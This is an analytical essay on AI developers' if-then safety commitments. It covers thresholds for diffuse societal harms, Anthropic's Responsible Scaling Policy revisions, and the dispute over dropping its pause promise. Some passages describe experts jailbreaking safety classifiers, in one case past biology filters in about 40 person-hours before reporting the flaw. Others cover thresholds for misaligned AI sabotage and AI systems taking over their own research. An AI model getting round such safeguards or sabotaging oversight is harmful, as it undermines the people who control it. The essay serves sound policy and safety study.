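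Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular content that AI produces. A government could use one of these as the "if" in an if-then rule. Nobody knows which levels would be dangerous, though, and the paper lists where such tipping points lie as an open research question.

### Leaving diffuse harm to other rules

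Anthropic gives a different answer in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic says the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, while its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns". This division is reasonable if the other measures work, since one document doesn't have to cover every risk.

A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't help when the harm comes from permitted use, as in the shopping example. Research on societal impacts could detect such a harm, but it isn't a substitute for an if-then commitment, because Anthropic's statement doesn't specify any finding that would oblige the company to change or withdraw a product.

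Anthropic's description of catastrophic risk is broad enough to include some gradual harms. One of its examples, "fundamental destabilization of global systems", would fit the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. The policy's four thresholds are narrower: two concern chemical and biological weapons, one automated research, and one sabotage by misaligned AI. The sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company can therefore make a threshold depend on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do.

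Laws can impose the consequences that a voluntary research program lacks. Chalkidis and Søgaard reviewed the technical documents for seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found that developers consistently considered discrimination and hate speech but paid little attention to deskilling and addiction. They suggest that this is partly because of legal obligations and partly because developers can identify a hateful or violent output directly, whereas damage to someone's thinking is hard to detect early. They say that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception. They also see no clear economic incentive for companies to encourage people to use their products less. The argument that other rules can address gradual harms is therefore strongest for harms that the law already covers, which do not include deskilling.

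Karnofsky's point that security and similar protections also help against unforeseen risks is limited here too. Strong security helps against any danger that begins with a stolen model, but no model is stolen in the shopping example. The companies run their own models, and the customers use them as intended.

### Thresholds for societal harms

Some societal risks can have a measurable trigger. One of the six thresholds Karnofsky sketched is the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective. Researchers have already estimated what it costs to change one vote through television advertising or canvassing. In a test of this ability, a persuasion expert would design the best possible campaign with the AI model, perhaps using conversations tailored to each voter. Testers would then randomly assign volunteers to the AI campaign or a traditional one and compare how many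 changed their planned vote per dollar spent.

This test measures what a campaigner could achieve deliberately, so it would not detect a gradual shift in opinion caused by millions of ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to persuade anyone. The response to a positive result is also uncertain. Karnofsky proposes a closer review, and thinks that in some cases the best measure might be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that rule-breakers gain no advantage. He chose political persuasion partly because it is easy to test. For other worries about manipulation and misinformation, he found few evaluation plans with a concrete link to a particular risk.

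The most detailed attempt to go further is *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley. They criticize company frameworks for focusing on the misuse of advanced capabilities and leaving out long-term effects such as large-scale discrimination. Their own first draft, in November 2024, also covered only capability-based risks. They widened it after workshops and policy developments persuaded them that the most likely insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical areas.

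| Risk | Proposed threshold | Could someone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds accepted industry standards and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes | Yes, with records of outcomes for each group |
| Job loss | Systems can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means to subsist | Not as written, because it gives no numbers |
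| Misinformation | False outputs cause immediate severe harm, which faster spread could make worse | Only in part, because "severe" is undefined |

For discrimination, Raman and colleagues note that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, as long as auditors also check outcomes for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. If a hiring tool selected 30 percent of applicants from one group and 21 percent from another, the ratio would be 0.7 and the tool would fail. This makes the ratio a usable trigger for a diffuse harm, because auditors can detect the pattern even if no single rejection is catastrophic or provably unfair.

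The other two thresholds are much less useful. The job-loss threshold depends on what support a government provides, which a developer can't control. The misinformation threshold requires immediate harm, so it leaves out the slow loss of trust that Raman and colleagues themselves describe. They give an example of a more exact rule, based on how far misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but leave the limits as the placeholders "x%" and "y%".

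Thresholds for other kinds of risk can be vague too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Still, a developer can test a model for weapons expertise before releasing it, whereas a hiring ratio can be calculated only after employers have used the tool on real applicants, and the employers hold the records. An if-then rule for discrimination would therefore have to give duties to the companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Raman and colleagues address their guidance mainly to developers and regulators, and in some cases they would require only stronger risk management, not a halt, when a model crosses a threshold.

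## Whether the triggers worked in practice

Anthropic's first use of its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, is the best test so far of whether an if-then commitment can work. Its policy put the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic acted when it could no longer make a good enough case that the new model's risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. No evaluation had shown that the model was dangerous.

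### What the ASL-3 trigger achieved

The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized this work largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Deploying the classifiers then required help from teams with other priorities. Engineers had to run them cheaply, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offer the models on other platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very much like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He saw the work from the inside, but he is also judging a policy he helped design.

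It is also unclear how much protection the classifiers give. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic called Oli, who helps run the LessWrong forum, estimated that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model. The example behind this estimate involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's new protections did not cover at the time. But one of the people behind the example replied that they had later got past the biology filters too, in roughly 40 person-hours, and had reported the flaw, which Anthropic then fixed. The amateur in Karnofsky's threat model has six months, so a week's work would not be much of an obstacle. However, experts did that work, and an amateur who sent many suspicious requests might be caught.

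The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that this focus on weights took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements. Employees also had different ideas about whether ASL-3 had to stop a sophisticated insider. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded such insiders from the standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and few employees could steal one. This may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it.

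Other developers followed Anthropic's example, and some added their own classifiers against biological weapons. Rules in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, though the developers still choose most of what goes into the frameworks. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious protections. In his experience, policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, so they are more willing to require what companies already do.

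### The grey zone

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so the company couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic was still in it, despite having supported a large laboratory trial.

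Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this kind the same month, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial of this size could miss an effect that matters. Suppose the novices formed two equal groups, and 5 percent of those without AI would succeed. By a standard calculation, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 20 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably miss an increase to 12 percent, though Karnofsky's example of a substantial chance of making a weapon was anything over 10 percent.

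The other difficulty is that laboratory studies are slow. Anthropic found that more powerful models become available before the results do. These studies provide better evidence than quick tests, which can keep up with new models but can't settle the question.

The same uncertainty affected the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

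A developer can respond to uncertainty by adding protections early, as Anthropic did, but it is harder to persuade others to act on the same evidence. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help convince governments and other companies, but it found that its own doubts made the case weak. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

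In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

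### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, it committed to whatever protections would keep the risk from its models acceptable, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and version 3.4 has the same structure.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
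|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least this strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, and on how Anthropic monitors them | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
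| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical AI development, and test models' alignment | Even state-backed users and malicious insiders are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

The right-hand column would probably require much stronger security. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as protection against states stealing model weights. Anthropic had previously presented that level as its own commitment.

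Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. In the Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its employees use, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

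One early result from the Roadmap is encouraging, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, but according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October 2026.

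### Why Karnofsky wanted to drop the pause

Karnofsky thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared a model had crossed one of the two highest thresholds, CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to slow down or stop even if nobody else did. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked these abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. But any company that tests its own models faces this pressure, and stricter consequences increase it.

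Karnofsky also thought the requirements at these levels were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing, potentially for several years, or limiting use of the models in ways that would slow the company just as much. The goals for ASL-4 were too daunting and abstract to create the same urgency among employees as ASL-3, which had been a difficult but achievable target.

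A pause might still have been worthwhile if it had persuaded others to stop. Karnofsky expected some rivals to treat it as an opportunity instead, and thought Anthropic would look alarmist without clear evidence of danger. He believes a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances in advance. This is a major retreat from the original case for if-then commitments, which was that people could agree on the conditions for a pause before they had to impose one.

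Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had required strong protections by default, with an exception that let the company lower them if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, explain that version 3.0 made weaker protections the default, and that Anthropic now promises to strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. These are still if-then commitments, but they depend on what other companies have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic admits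 that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause. He decided against it partly because he doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone. Other developers might instead learn that they could abandon a commitment once it became inconvenient.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

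Anthropic could always revise the RSP. But as PC Gamer pointed out after the change, Anthropic had also written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. By Oli's account, Anthropic employees told Oli more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Oli had warned them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it.

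Hubinger, one of the employees Oli quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the RSP required, and that it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. Oli answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger is right about the text, but people who asked whether Anthropic would pause wanted to know what it would do, and Oli predicted that more accurately.

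In the same exchange, Hubinger wrote that his case for RSPs had always depended on company policies becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen", and that people should give it less weight. He described version 3 as an attempt to reduce risk through transparency instead. Oli concluded that the effort spent on conditional commitments had been a huge waste and that people should campaign for immediate limits on AI. Karnofsky disagreed because he had seen even less political support for immediate limits.

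Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal of RSPs. His 2024 primer partly supports him, since it discussed escape clauses and the risk that careful developers would fall behind. But it also described delay as part of the commitment, so readers had good reason to expect a delay.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to keep a promise it would not honor. Anthropic has also kept its existing protections, and they know of no other leading developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still believe the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with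 unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report probably won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

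### The automated-research threshold

The most precise threshold in version 3.4 concerns using AI to do AI research. Anthropic considers it met if a developer's models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

The acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

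Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in one year.

Measuring the real rate is much harder. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", but METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures (both estimates are described in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold yearly gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it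 plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the 9-fold example, that range would mean a yearly gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that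 Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its judgment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects but has not yet observed. As Zinner points out, a company that waited for benchmark results might recognize the acceleration too late. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

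Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not provide the security required at a similar threshold, AI R&D-5. Under version 3.4, once it crosses the threshold, it must carry out the plans in the table and get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report, but it does not have to stop. Less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met one of the thresholds that most worried Karnofsky.

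### A delay outside the policy

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

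A company can evidently delay a model without having promised to, but Anthropic did not tie this delay to a published condition, so outsiders cannot know what would make it do so again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he wants. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but now proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

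Such a limit could make the automated-research threshold a legal requirement, with a regulator deciding whether a company had crossed it. Congress has not yet passed such a limit. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each of the three main proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December.
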